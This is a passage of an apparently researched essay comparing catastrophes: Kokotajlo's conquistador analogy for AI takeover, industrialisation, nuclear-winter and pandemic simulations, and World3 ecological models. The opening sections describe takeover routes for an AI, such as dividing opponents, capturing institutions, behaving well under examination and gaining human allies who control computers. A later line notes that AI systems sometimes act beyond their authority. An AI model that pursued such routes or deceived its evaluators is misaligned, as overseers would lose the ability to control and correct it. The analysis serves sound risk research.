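In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses the Spanish conquests to argue that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everybody else combined. He reasons that a small force can win if it sets its opponents against one another and captures the institutions through which they act. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that further reading in history had not changed his overall opinion. He also warns that he is not a historian and that one set of cases doesn't prove anything about AI.

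Disease is the obvious difference. The Spaniards did not plan the epidemics, and without them the defenders might have recovered from the first shock. The conquests of the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, the third man in Kokotajlo's title, weaken this objection. Between 1510 and 1515 he took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, key ports around the Indian Ocean, without such help from disease. But he could supply and defend these ports from the sea, and he left the great inland empires alone.

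The Spaniards also had a base that their opponents could not reach. Ships brought men, horses and gunpowder from the Caribbean and Spain, whereas an AI would begin on computers that people own, power and can switch off. The Aztecs had no time to study the Spaniards before they arrived, but developers can examine an AI system for months before its release. These advantages would shrink if the system learned to behave well under examination, or if it had human allies who controlled the computers, much as Cortés had allies with their own armies.

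Famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 the Spanish commander Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida and led about 300 men inland, of whom four survived. A fair estimate of how often small expeditions overthrow large societies must include failures like his. Estimates of how long states last have the same problem if they omit states that left no ruins.

The analogy understates the danger of superintelligence in one respect. The Spaniards wanted native people to work in their fields and mines, so they had some reason to keep them alive, however brutally they treated them. A system that could run its own mines and factories would lack that reason. The conquests are relevant to Carlsmith's fifth step, in which a serious failure grows into the disempowerment of nearly everyone, but they provide no evidence on the earlier steps, such as whether AI systems would seek power.

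### The Industrial Revolution

Industrialisation changed ordinary life as thoroughly as any collapse, yet Britain, where it began, kept its monarchy, Parliament and courts throughout. The transition was often violent. Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their livelihoods. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Parliament later passed reforms, extending the vote in 1832 and creating the first factory inspectors in 1833 to enforce limits on child labour.

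Those inspectors came 62 years after Richard Arkwright began building his first water-powered cotton mill. If the same changes had happened ten times faster, Parliament would have had about six years to introduce inspectors.

Britain is also the most favourable case. Industrial countries used steamships, railways and machine-made guns to conquer countries that had not industrialised. European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914. The Industrial Revolution ended self-government in the societies they conquered, even though it had started on another continent and nobody had designed it for that purpose. Similarly, the country or company that leads in AI might keep its own institutions while others lose theirs.

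### Recovery

After Rome fell, Western Europe still had something to rebuild from. Most people were farmers and went on farming. Monasteries copied books, Constantinople remained a functioning Roman capital, and in the eleventh century Italian scholars began to study the emperor Justinian's compilation of Roman law, about five hundred years after he issued it. Recovery was slow, but the survivors had neighbours to trade with and learn from.

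Repeated crises can make recovery harder. *Resilience* summarises the example of the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, maize farmers who went through crises around the years 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Population, harvests and town life declined each time, violence rose, and each recovery was slower than the one before. Four crises in one region are a small sample, but they fit the idea that a society can survive several shocks and still lose its ability to survive the next.

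In a global collapse, no outside country could help. Tainter argues that a single nation can no longer collapse as ancient ones did, because another state would absorb it or prop it up, or its own people would have to keep supporting its complex institutions. Somalia is a counterexample, since it had no effective central government for about two decades after 1991 and no neighbour annexed it. But Somalis could still use foreign currency and imported goods, including telephone equipment. They couldn't have imported these goods if the countries that make them had failed too. Tainter also expects an overwhelming loss of life if an industrial society collapses, because so many of its people can't produce food.

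Even so, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) and Haydn Belfield (2023) argue that a global collapse would probably not lead to human extinction, and that the survivors could well rebuild. If a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of today's eight billion people, 80 million would remain, which is more than most estimates of the world's population when the first states appeared. The survivors would have crops that earlier farmers had improved, libraries, and refined metal in the ruins. But previous generations have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, and nobody has ever rebuilt an industrial economy without help from another one.

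This reasoning assumes that, however many people, skills and materials remained, the survivors would be free to decide how to rebuild. After a loss of control over AI, all eight billion people might be alive and every factory intact, yet people might be unable to restore their own government because a more capable system prevented it. The Spanish conquests are the closest precedent, because the new rulers stayed. Many people in Mexico survived, kept their languages and farmed their land, but they could not restore the Aztec state. Mexico became independent in 1821, three centuries after the fall of Tenochtitlan, under leaders who mostly spoke Spanish.

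## Simulations of nuclear war and severe pandemics

Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, which ended after two were dropped. No plague as deadly as the Black Death has struck a country whose cities depend on electricity and daily deliveries of food. Researchers therefore have to simulate such disasters. Their models calculate weather, harvests and infections in some detail but contain very little about governments, so any conclusion about civil order needs further assumptions.

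### From warheads to famine

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires over a wide area at once. If there is enough fuel and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, and its rising column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain usually washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain. Sunlight heats it and lifts it further, so it can spread around the world and dim the sun for years. During this period, called a nuclear winter, the ground cools, less rain falls, and crops fail in countries far from the war.

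Lili Xia and her co-authors (2022) quantified the later steps in this chain. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, fed the resulting weather into models of crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people the remaining food could support. In the five smaller cases, India and Pakistan fight each other. In the largest, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and warheads also hit China. Yields are in kilotons, and the Hiroshima bomb's was about 15.

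| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
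| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

With 5 million tonnes of soot, average temperatures over farmland fall by up to 1.5°C and the main crops yield 7 per cent fewer calories, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cools by almost 15°C and crops yield about 90 per cent less in the third and fourth years. For comparison, the whole Earth was about 5°C colder in the last ice age. In all but the smallest war, hunger kills at least 14 times as many people as the explosions do, and most of those who starve are in countries that no warhead hit.

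Ultraviolet light could add to the damage. Hot soot speeds up the destruction of ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground once the soot clears and no longer shades it. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which a war producing 150 million tonnes of soot destroyed up to about 75 per cent of the world's ozone. The crop model used by Xia and her co-authors does not include the added ultraviolet light.

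### How much soot would rise

All of these results depend on the amount of soot at the start. As *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) explains, most climate simulations begin with a chosen mass of smoke at a chosen height, so they can't show whether fires would put it there. The mass is a product of several uncertain quantities:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel burned × soot per tonne of fuel × share of soot that rises high enough

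If four of these five quantities were half as large as expected, the estimate would fall from 150 million tonnes to about 9 million, and the predicted outcome would shift from a global famine to something closer to the effects of the smallest war in the table. Underestimates would multiply in the same way.

*Extinction of the human species* contrasts the estimates of Xia et al. with those of Reisner et al., who expect cities to produce less soot and less of it to spread. Wildfires provide a partial test. Smoke from the fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, rose further as sunlight warmed it and stayed up for months, as the nuclear winter models predict. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the smallest amount in the table, and forests burn differently from concrete cities.

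In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), Ross writes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling likely, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. Both sides largely agree that a lot of soot at high altitude would cool the planet. Ross suspects the laboratories of protecting a strategy that relies on being able to strike first, since a country has less reason to attack if doing so would ruin its own harvests. He admits that the university scientists weren't politically neutral either. Motives may explain why people emphasise different uncertainties, but they aren't evidence of how much soot a burning suburb produces.

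The US Congress requested the National Academies' independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models, did not estimate deaths and was instructed to leave out radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty grows with each step in the causal chain and is greatest for the fires and the response of human societies. Researchers know little about how much combustible material modern cities contain, how rubble burns or how much soot rain would remove. The committee therefore wanted different groups to run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

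The committee also questioned the size of the wars in earlier studies, some of which had every country firing its whole arsenal. It thought about half was more likely. The largest of its four proposed scenarios has 2,000 warheads, and the others have 400, 150 and one. If each warhead produced as much soot as in the largest war in the table, 2,000 warheads would send up about 68 million tonnes. Attacks on missile silos in open country would produce less, and attacks on oil refineries could produce more.

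The United Nations is also conducting a review, its first since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war, with a report due in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, 144 countries voted in favour, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. The panel first met in 2025 and had another session scheduled in Geneva for September 2026. That November, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works on disarmament, described the panel's work as still under way.

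Masao Tomonaga, an atomic bomb survivor and one of the panel's deputy chairs, told reporters at the first meeting that he hoped to show nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (The Japan Times). But roughly a billion people survive even in the 150-million-tonne simulation, and according to *Extinction of the human species*, a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

### Blast, hunger and the loss of government

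Models of nuclear war estimate how many people would die in the explosions and how many would starve afterwards, but not whether survivors would have a functioning government. To estimate deaths from the explosions, researchers combine the effects of each weapon with the number of people living near its target. Estimates of starvation depend as much on the assumed rule for who gets the food as on the weather.

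Xia and her co-authors assume that countries stop trading food. They estimate that ending all food trade would leave about 5 per cent of the world, or some 350 million people, without enough food even with no war and normal harvests. That is more than the 255 million who lack enough food in their smallest war scenario, which assumes that people eat half of the grain they now feed to animals. Hunger in that scenario therefore results mostly from the assumption about trade.

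Politics makes an even greater difference in the war with 47 million tonnes of soot. If each country keeps its own food, 2.5 billion people have none. If countries shared food equally across the world, households wasted none, and people ate all the grain now used as animal feed, the same harvests could keep everyone alive, though in the largest war even perfect sharing would not be enough. No government has run such a scheme, and hungry countries would have strong reasons to close their borders. The model doesn't predict whether they would, because it takes trade as an input that is either on or off.

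The models leave out other things that would make matters better or worse. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, and factories could make food that needs little sunlight. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether people could live on such foods after the 150-million-tonne war, but its diets depend on how well industry, energy supplies and trade have survived. Shortages of fuel, fertiliser and working machines would make matters worse, but Xia and her co-authors assume that farmers outside the target areas still have all three.

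None of this shows what would happen to a government. A country could lose its capital and most of its ministers within an hour and still have a working army, or keep its ministers but lose control of the countryside when rations run out. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) calls nuclear war a "global systems crisis" and gives examples of how damage could spread. Ports that rarely freeze would need icebreakers before food ships could enter, and hospitals everywhere would run short of imported medicines for years. The National Academies add hoarding, mass flight and the loss of civil liberties. Such effects could plausibly bring down a state, but neither source estimates how often they would.

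The best evidence about which countries would keep a government is indirect, because it concerns food supply. In the largest simulated war, most northern countries lose nearly all their food, while Australia can still feed itself because its wheat grows well in cooler weather. New Zealand also suffers less than most. Both countries could keep police, courts and elections, provided they could do without imported fuel and spare parts and cope with refugees. Civil order might therefore survive there even if it collapsed across the Northern Hemisphere.

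### How a pandemic could stop essential services

The share of a population that a disease kills is the share it infects multiplied by the share of infected people who die. The first depends on the reproduction number R, the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. If people mix at random and never change their behaviour, the share z who eventually catch the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

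The equation predicts that about 58 per cent of the population would be infected if R = 1.5, and about 94 per cent if R = 3. To kill 15 per cent of the world's population, which is Bostrom's threshold, the first disease would have to kill about a quarter of those it infected and the second about a sixth. Real epidemics usually infect fewer people than the equation predicts because frightened people avoid one another. This saves lives, but it can also endanger them if the people who run power stations stay at home.

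The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed about 4,800 people in Liberia, roughly one in a thousand. Yet the rice harvest fell by 12 per cent nationally and by up to 25 per cent in the worst-affected districts, largely because people feared infection, according to Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*. They are concerned about a disease as lethal as Ebola that spreads much more easily.

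Suppose a disease infects 60 per cent of the population in twelve weeks and kills half of those infected, so 30 per cent of the population dies, as in the lower estimates for the Black Death. New infections start at 0.5 per cent of the population in week 1, roughly double each week until they reach 14.5 per cent in week 6, stay there in week 7, and then fall at the same pace. Workers in electricity, water and food catch the disease as often as everyone else. Infected workers stay at home for the next two weeks, then either die or return to work. Fear also keeps 10 per cent of healthy workers at home in week 4, 20 per cent in week 5, 30 per cent in week 6 and 40 per cent from week 7.

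Utilities plan for staff absence. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, TriplePundit cited an industry report that electricity companies could expect up to 40 per cent of their staff to be ill or in quarantine. In the example, supply begins to fail when 40 per cent of staff are absent, although this is a planning figure and not a measured limit. All figures except those in the last column are rounded percentages of the original workforce.

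| Week | Ill | Dead | At home out of fear | Total absent | Share of eventual deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 1% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 19 | 25 | 3% |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 26 | 40 | 6% |
| 7 | 22 | 4 | 30 | 56 | 13% |
| 8 | 29 | 8 | 25 | 62 | 26% |

Absence passes 40 per cent at the end of week 6, when at least seven-eighths of the deaths from the disease are still to come. If the system could run until 60 per cent of workers were absent, it would fail in week 8, with about three-quarters of the deaths still to come. Without fear, absence would peak at about 37 per cent in week 9 and never reach the limit. In this example, the disease is deadly enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, but supplies stop only if fear adds to the absence.

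Failures could also compound. Food factories need electricity and clean water, and water pumps need electricity. If the electricity, water and food sectors each worked at 60 per cent and the shortages multiplied, food output would fall to about 22 per cent of normal. If electricity companies gave priority to pumps and bakeries while offices were closed, food output might stay near 60 per cent. Mulhall and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people who lose their water supply can't wash or stay at home, so more of them fall ill and fewer are left to repair the pumps.

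An average also doesn't show whether the missing workers are the ones who are hardest to replace. Mulhall and colleagues point out that control-room operators work close together, so one infection can send a whole shift into quarantine, and an unprepared company could run out of operators within weeks. A nuclear power station needs hundreds of specialists on site for refuelling every 18 to 24 months. Depending on which workers were missing, the electricity supply could fail with only a few per cent of the workforce absent or continue with half of it absent.

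Workers could plausibly stay at home while society broke down, because each bears the whole risk of going in and makes only a small difference to whether the power stays on. If each week at work adds 5 percentage points to the chance of infection, it adds a one in 4,000 risk of death from a disease that kills one in 200 of those it infects, and a one in 40 risk from a disease that kills half of them. Workers also risk infecting their families.

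Good protective equipment would change that calculation. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 27 million workers it could not do without in the first three months of an extreme pandemic. They would need about 33 million respirators effective against a very contagious disease, and the country could quickly find about 7 million, most of them in private workplaces. National stockpiles alone might be enough to protect the people who make and deliver more respirators. Mulhall and colleagues recommend planning now to distribute the rest and to house key workers at their workplaces.

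### What COVID-19 showed

COVID-19 reached nearly every country and closed much of the world economy, but governments kept working. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and recovered the next year. Both figures are far below Bostrom's thresholds. Dozens of countries postponed elections, but South Korea held a parliamentary election in April 2020, with the highest turnout for one since the 1990s.

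Authority held up better than many people might have expected. National Geographic reported that at one point 42 American states had ordered 316 million people to stay at home, with exceptions for essential workers. CISA, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure, published a list of jobs that might count as essential. Organisations also improvised. Good Morning America reported that 37 employees of New York's electricity grid operator moved into trailers at its control centres to avoid catching the virus at home.

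There were still weak points. Mulhall and colleagues collected figures showing that a third of American water utilities had staff shortages that affected their work, and that meat processing fell by up to 40 per cent at its lowest point. Total farm output fell by only 2.6 per cent in 2020. Losing the water supply would be more serious than a few weeks of reduced meat supply in a rich country, because people cannot survive that long without water.

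COVID-19 is a limited guide to a worse pandemic because it killed less than 1 per cent of the people it infected, on most estimates, and relatively few of those were of working age. Goldin (2021) adds that many essential workers had no choice but to go in. They might give up their jobs instead if going in carried a substantial chance of dying. The pandemic showed that institutions can survive a very large number of infections, but it hardly tested whether they can survive the deaths of many of their staff.

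### Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

Future plagues could be worse than any in the past. Evolution favours microbes that spread, and killing the host is often a side effect or even a disadvantage. A person who wanted to cause mass death would not be limited in this way, and might also release a pathogen in several places at once. Mulhall and colleagues therefore argue that planners should not consider only natural outbreaks. Advances in biology, to which AI systems now contribute, could reduce the skill needed for such an attack.

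A dangerous pathogen design could cause civilisational collapse only if somebody wanted to use it and made it work, and the pathogen then kept spreading after people isolated themselves and governments closed borders. No historical record shows how often all of this would happen, so assessments of engineered pandemics rely heavily on judgement. The essential-worker mechanism is the same whatever the origin of the disease, but news that an attack was deliberate, and that more might follow, would probably increase the fear.

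Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, are a more speculative danger. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that control ordinary bacteria might not attack them. The scientists thought creating one would take at least a decade and urged researchers not to try unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

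If the warning about mirror bacteria is right, they might live in soil and water, so an outbreak would not end when it ran out of people to infect. They might also attack crops. The result would be more like an ecological failure than a pandemic, and survivors could not count on the danger passing. But the warning is inferred from how immune systems and microbes work, and researchers cannot safely test all of it.

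### The five questions

| | Nuclear war | Severe pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does it come? | Explosions within hours or days, hunger over the following years | Weeks to months |
| What warning is there? | Perhaps a political crisis, then about half an hour for long-range missiles | Early cases, if doctors recognise them and governments act |
| What does it destroy? | People, cities, power grids and harvests | People and their skills, while buildings and records remain |
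| Who is left in charge? | Surviving governments, armies or local leaders | Surviving governments or local leaders |
| Is recovery possible? | Probably, but uncertain after the largest wars | Probably, but uncertain if essential services collapse |

Nuclear war and a severe pandemic can both begin suddenly, and both, unlike a loss of control over AI, would leave people in charge of whatever is left. After a pandemic, the factories would still be standing, and survivors could restart many of them if enough people knew how. Each month of delay would make this harder, as reservoirs emptied and stocks spoiled. After a large nuclear war, soot would harm harvests for about a decade, so survivors in the north would face several years of hunger before they could rebuild much.

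The survivors could also fight again. If the National Academies are right that a country at war would probably fire about half of its nuclear weapons, many of the rest could remain when the survivors began to compete for food.

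## Models of ecological failure

Ecological failure could cause hunger over decades, as people degrade the soil, water, forests and climate that farming depends on. A nuclear winter would ruin harvests within a year or two. Researchers study ecological failure using models of the world economy, records of how crops and people respond to heat, and the opinions of experts. The evidence on damage to nature is good, but the evidence on how that damage affects governments is much weaker.

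### How growth overshoots a limit

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international group, introduced the best-known model, World3. World3 follows population, industry, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) describes two feedback loops that drive growth in the model. A larger population has more children, after a delay of 15 to 30 years, and more investment builds more factories, which pay for more investment.

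Growth overshoots a limit if people respond too late. Suppose that pollution takes 20 years to damage harvests and that emissions grow by 3 per cent a year. By the time the damage becomes intolerable, emissions are 80 per cent above the level that caused it. Even if emissions stopped rising that day, harvests would keep getting worse for another 20 years.

In the book's "standard run", which assumes no change of course, resources run short first. Industrial output then falls, so farms receive less investment, food runs short and death rates rise. According to Resilience, industrial output in this run falls from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s.

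A stock of resources that would last 100 years at today's rate of use lasts only 47 years if use grows by 3 per cent a year, and a stock twice as large lasts 66 years. When the modellers doubled the stock in World3, growth continued for longer, and pollution rather than resource depletion caused the collapse. Of the four scenarios that researchers usually compare with real data, only the one in which people deliberately stabilise population and industry avoids overshoot.

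### Checking the model against the record

Graham Turner found that 30 and then 40 years of data fitted the standard run best. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) found a closer match with two other scenarios, one with doubled resources and the other with very rapid technical progress. The scenarios are hard to tell apart because they rise in much the same way and differ mainly in what follows, so a good fit so far is weak evidence of a collapse to come.

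Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model itself. Their program varied 35 of the model's settings to fit eight series of data, most covering about 50 years, and reduced the overall error by 18 per cent. The adjusted model still shows a collapse, between 2024 and 2030, because resources run out. Pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the standard run.

Some of the new settings are hard to believe. One raises the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75 to 102 per cent, which is impossible. The fit also became worse for food and human welfare. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues had already pointed out in *Understanding Global Systems Today* (2015) that the model's measures of resources and pollution are difficult to check against data. Nebel and colleagues used fossil fuel consumption to stand for all resources, but if people burned less coal because solar power was cheaper,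 the data would look the same as if coal were running out.

They warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the model's equations hold only while the curves are rising, since people would reorganise the economy in a collapse. The steep declines that make the graphs alarming are therefore the least supported part. The article *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* compares the projected slump in industry with motor vehicle production, which has not followed it. This is only one industry, and the predicted period runs to 2030, but so far the projected date of the slump looks too early.

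### Prices and invention

Economists have objected since the 1970s that the model leaves out most of what people do about scarcity. When a resource runs short its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and invent substitutes. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over ten years, after adjusting for inflation. Simon won, although the world had gained some 800 million people. He might well have lost the same bet between 2000 and 2010, when metal prices rose sharply.

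Whether a resource runs out depends on whether its use per unit of output falls faster than the economy grows. In the earlier example of a 100-year stock, suppose the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. If each unit of output needs 2 per cent less of the resource every year, total use still grows and the stock lasts about 71 years. If each unit needs 4 per cent less, total use shrinks by about 1 per cent a year and the stock never runs out. Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about whether efficiency can improve that fast for centuries.

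The objection is stronger for metals than for the climate. The owner of a copper mine charges more when copper is scarce, but nobody owns the atmosphere, so a factory that damages it pays nothing unless a government makes it pay. Prices can therefore prevent ecological failure only if institutions set some of them.

### From failed harvests to failed states

World3 does not model governments. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines how climate change could cause them to collapse. It defines societal collapse as political fragmentation or state failure together with a fairly rapid and lasting loss of capital and of a society's identity. In the route it describes, crops fail in several regions at once, food prices jump, people leave their homes, conflicts break out or worsen, and weak states fail. Kemp, Xu and colleagues expect this to begin in some regions and spread to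 others.

The link between heat and harvests has the best evidence. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that the four leading maize regions would all lose more than a tenth of their crop in 7 per cent of years if the world warmed by 2°C, and in 86 per cent of years at 4°C. Even at 2°C, there would be roughly an even chance of such a year in any decade. Whether people then starve depends on food stocks and trade, as it does in the models of nuclear winter. In 2010, heat, drought and fire destroyed 17 per cent of Russia's wheat, and Russia banned exports. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) lists the resulting rise in prices as one of many causes of the Arab Spring.

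The UK government cites a finding that each percentage-point rise in food insecurity leads 1.9 per cent more people to migrate. It also cites an estimate that a disease of coffee plants displaced 373,000 people in Central America between 2012 and 2014. Nobody knows whether such figures would apply if whole regions became hard to farm. Kemp and colleagues calculate that by about 2070 some 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million now. That figure includes everyone living in those places, even those who would stay. The calculation is based on 2.8°C of warming by 2070, whereas Kemp and colleagues expect about 2.4°C by 2100 if countries keep their pledges for 2030.

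The later links rest mostly on assumption. Kemp and colleagues call the relationship between climate and conflict complicated, with the clearest danger in places that already have ethnic conflict. To show where states might fail, they lay a map of future heat over an index of how fragile states were in 2021. They admit that this is a rough guide, since a state can change completely in fifty years. South Korea, for example, was a poor dictatorship in the 1970s. There is no measurement of the final step, from several failed states to a global collapse. Kemp and colleagues present their article as a plan for research, and note that only 9 per cent of 2,143 papers on climate and health discussed extreme effects or risks such as famine and conflict.

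Critics, including Matthew Burgess and Roger Pielke Jr., reply that researchers already rely too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues counter that, by their count, reports by the UN's climate panel give less coverage to warming of 3°C or more than its likelihood justifies. Both complaints could be correct, because moderate emissions could still produce severe warming. The panel's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the world by 3°C, but the panel also gives an 18 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C.

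### What the latest assessments say

Planetary boundaries are scientists' estimates of how much human pressure nine natural processes, such as the climate and the flow of fresh water, can safely take. By 2023 people had crossed six of them. In 2025 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported that they had crossed a seventh, for ocean acidity. Crossing a boundary raises the risk of serious damage, but it does not determine when that damage will happen. Carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s, and world food production has grown greatly since.

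A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system changes to a new state and does not return when the pressure eases. In one model that Kemp and colleagues cite, warming of about 2°C commits the West Antarctic ice sheet to ice loss that cooling back to today's temperatures would not reverse. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point.

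The UK government's assessment links such thresholds to national security. It judges with high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a path to collapse, meaning a loss of function beyond repair. It gives each ecosystem in the table a "realistic possibility", or a chance of about 40 to 50 per cent, of beginning to collapse from the date shown.

| Ecosystem | Collapse could start from | Time to run its course | Confidence |
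|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs, South East Asia | 2030 | 10 years | Medium |
| Himalayas | 2030 | 50 to 1,000 years | Medium |
| Boreal forests, Russia and Canada | 2030 | 40 to 100 years | Low |
| Mangroves, South East Asia | 2050 | Uncertain | Medium |
| Amazon rainforest | 2050 | 50 to 100 years | Low |
| Congo Basin | 2050 | Uncertain | Low |

The government thinks the Amazon forest is likely to collapse once people have cleared 20 to 25 per cent of it, if temperatures and fires also increase, though it says the true threshold could be higher or lower. People have already cleared 17 per cent.

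Britain imports 40 per cent of its food. If two or more of the world's main farming regions failed, prices would "almost certainly" rise steeply, and the government doubts that Britain could keep its people securely fed if countries began to compete for food. It has only moderate confidence in its judgements about such effects on people, and less in those about conflict and instability. The document describes a reasonable worst case for Britain to prepare for, not a forecast.

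### A thousand simulated years

The thousand-year simulation by Blanco and colleagues covers recovery as well as collapse. Each civilisation has a level of technology, T, and a stock of resources, R. In every active year

T increases by r, and R decreases by δ

where r and δ are constants. In a collapse, whether from R reaching zero or from a random disaster, the civilisation loses a fixed share of its technology. It then lies dormant for a number of years, after which R returns to a set fraction of its original size and growth resumes.

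Blanco and colleagues ran each of their ten futures 200 times, with small random changes to most of the settings. The table gives the basic settings for seven of the futures, and the share of the thousand years in which the civilisation was active.

| Scenario | First stock lasts (years) | Yearly chance of disaster | Dormant period (years) | Stock restored | Time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
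| Golden Age, Out of Eden | For ever | 0 | None | All | 100% |
| Transhumanism | 25,000 | 0.05% | 20 | 80% | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 692 | 0 | 70 | 35% | 91% |
| Ouroboros | 615 | 0 | 70 | 35% | 87% |
| Restoration | 267 | 0.1% | 60 | 20% | 57% |
| Living with the Land | 240 | 0 | 100 | 10% | 38% |

The other three (Big Brother is Watching, Wild West and Sword of Damocles) collapsed in every run, as did the last four in the table. Big Brother, an authoritarian state short of resources, collapsed nearly ten times in an average run.

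Much of this follows from the settings. Golden Age and Out of Eden cannot collapse, because they use up no resources and face no disasters. Living with the Land is active for 240 years and then for six spells of 24 years, each after a century of dormancy. That makes 384 years out of 1,000, almost exactly the simulated result. Blanco and colleagues describe this society as low-impact, yet oddly they set it to use up resources faster than any of the others.

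The simulation is more useful for showing how strongly recovery affects the frequency of collapse. In Ouroboros, a society that restores 15 per cent of its stock after each collapse collapses three times in a thousand years, while one that restores 60 per cent collapses only once. Blanco and colleagues therefore recommend investing in seed vaults and in stores of practical knowledge that survivors could understand. The advice is sensible, but the model cannot be used to estimate how much a seed vault would raise the percentage restored. It also cannot represent a permanent collapse, because the stock always returns.

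Technology in the model never affects resources, so a civilisation cannot invent something that relieves a shortage or that uses up its stock faster. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, which leaves out both the economists' objection and the singularity.

### Limits and the singularity

Forecasts of ecological collapse and of a singularity both extrapolate past growth, but they differ on whether limits will stop it or invention will keep ahead of those limits. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) thinks that each forecast could be right for a time. Superintelligence would loosen the limits at first, because with enough energy and knowledge it could recover minerals that people have scattered as waste. Energy would then become the main constraint, and faster growth could soon use up the gain.

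Waste heat would limit energy use even if clean fuel were unlimited. All the energy people use ends up as heat, which now warms the planet roughly a seventieth as much as their greenhouse gases and other pollution do. If energy use from sources such as nuclear fusion grew by 3 per cent a year, this heat would match the current warming effect of that pollution in about 140 years. If energy use doubled every year, as in the faster versions of an intelligence explosion, that would take about six years. AI is already adding to energy demand. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a projection that data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023.

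Ecological failure differs most from a sudden loss of control over AI in how much warning it gives. Scientists can measure a shrinking forest for decades before it collapses, though they may not know at what point it will collapse. But governments may not act on the warning. In the preface to the survey by Beard and colleagues, the astronomer Martin Rees argues that politicians have little reason to deal with slow, global dangers that will do most of their harm after they have left office. In Britain, for example, RUSI's *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse* says that the prime minister's office reportedly delayed publication of the government's assessment. The assessment appeared only after a freedom of information request, according to The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds*.

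The damage would also be uneven. Countries that depend on reefs for fish, or on Himalayan rivers for water, would suffer long before those with spare farmland. Some governments would probably keep working after others failed, and could send food or take in refugees unless they closed their borders. People would remain in charge, as they would after a war or a plague. But even a well-run government could not revive an extinct species or restore an ice sheet in any period that matters to its citizens. A society might therefore recover its institutions and still have to feed itself from poorer land.

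## Tests of AI systems and incidents involving them

By the end of 2026, researchers had evidence from existing AI systems on two premises of the singularity argument: that AI speeds up AI research, and that AI systems sometimes act beyond their authority. Most of this evidence concerns agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code.

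### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a system completes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the system's time horizon. When t equals h, the system succeeds half the time.

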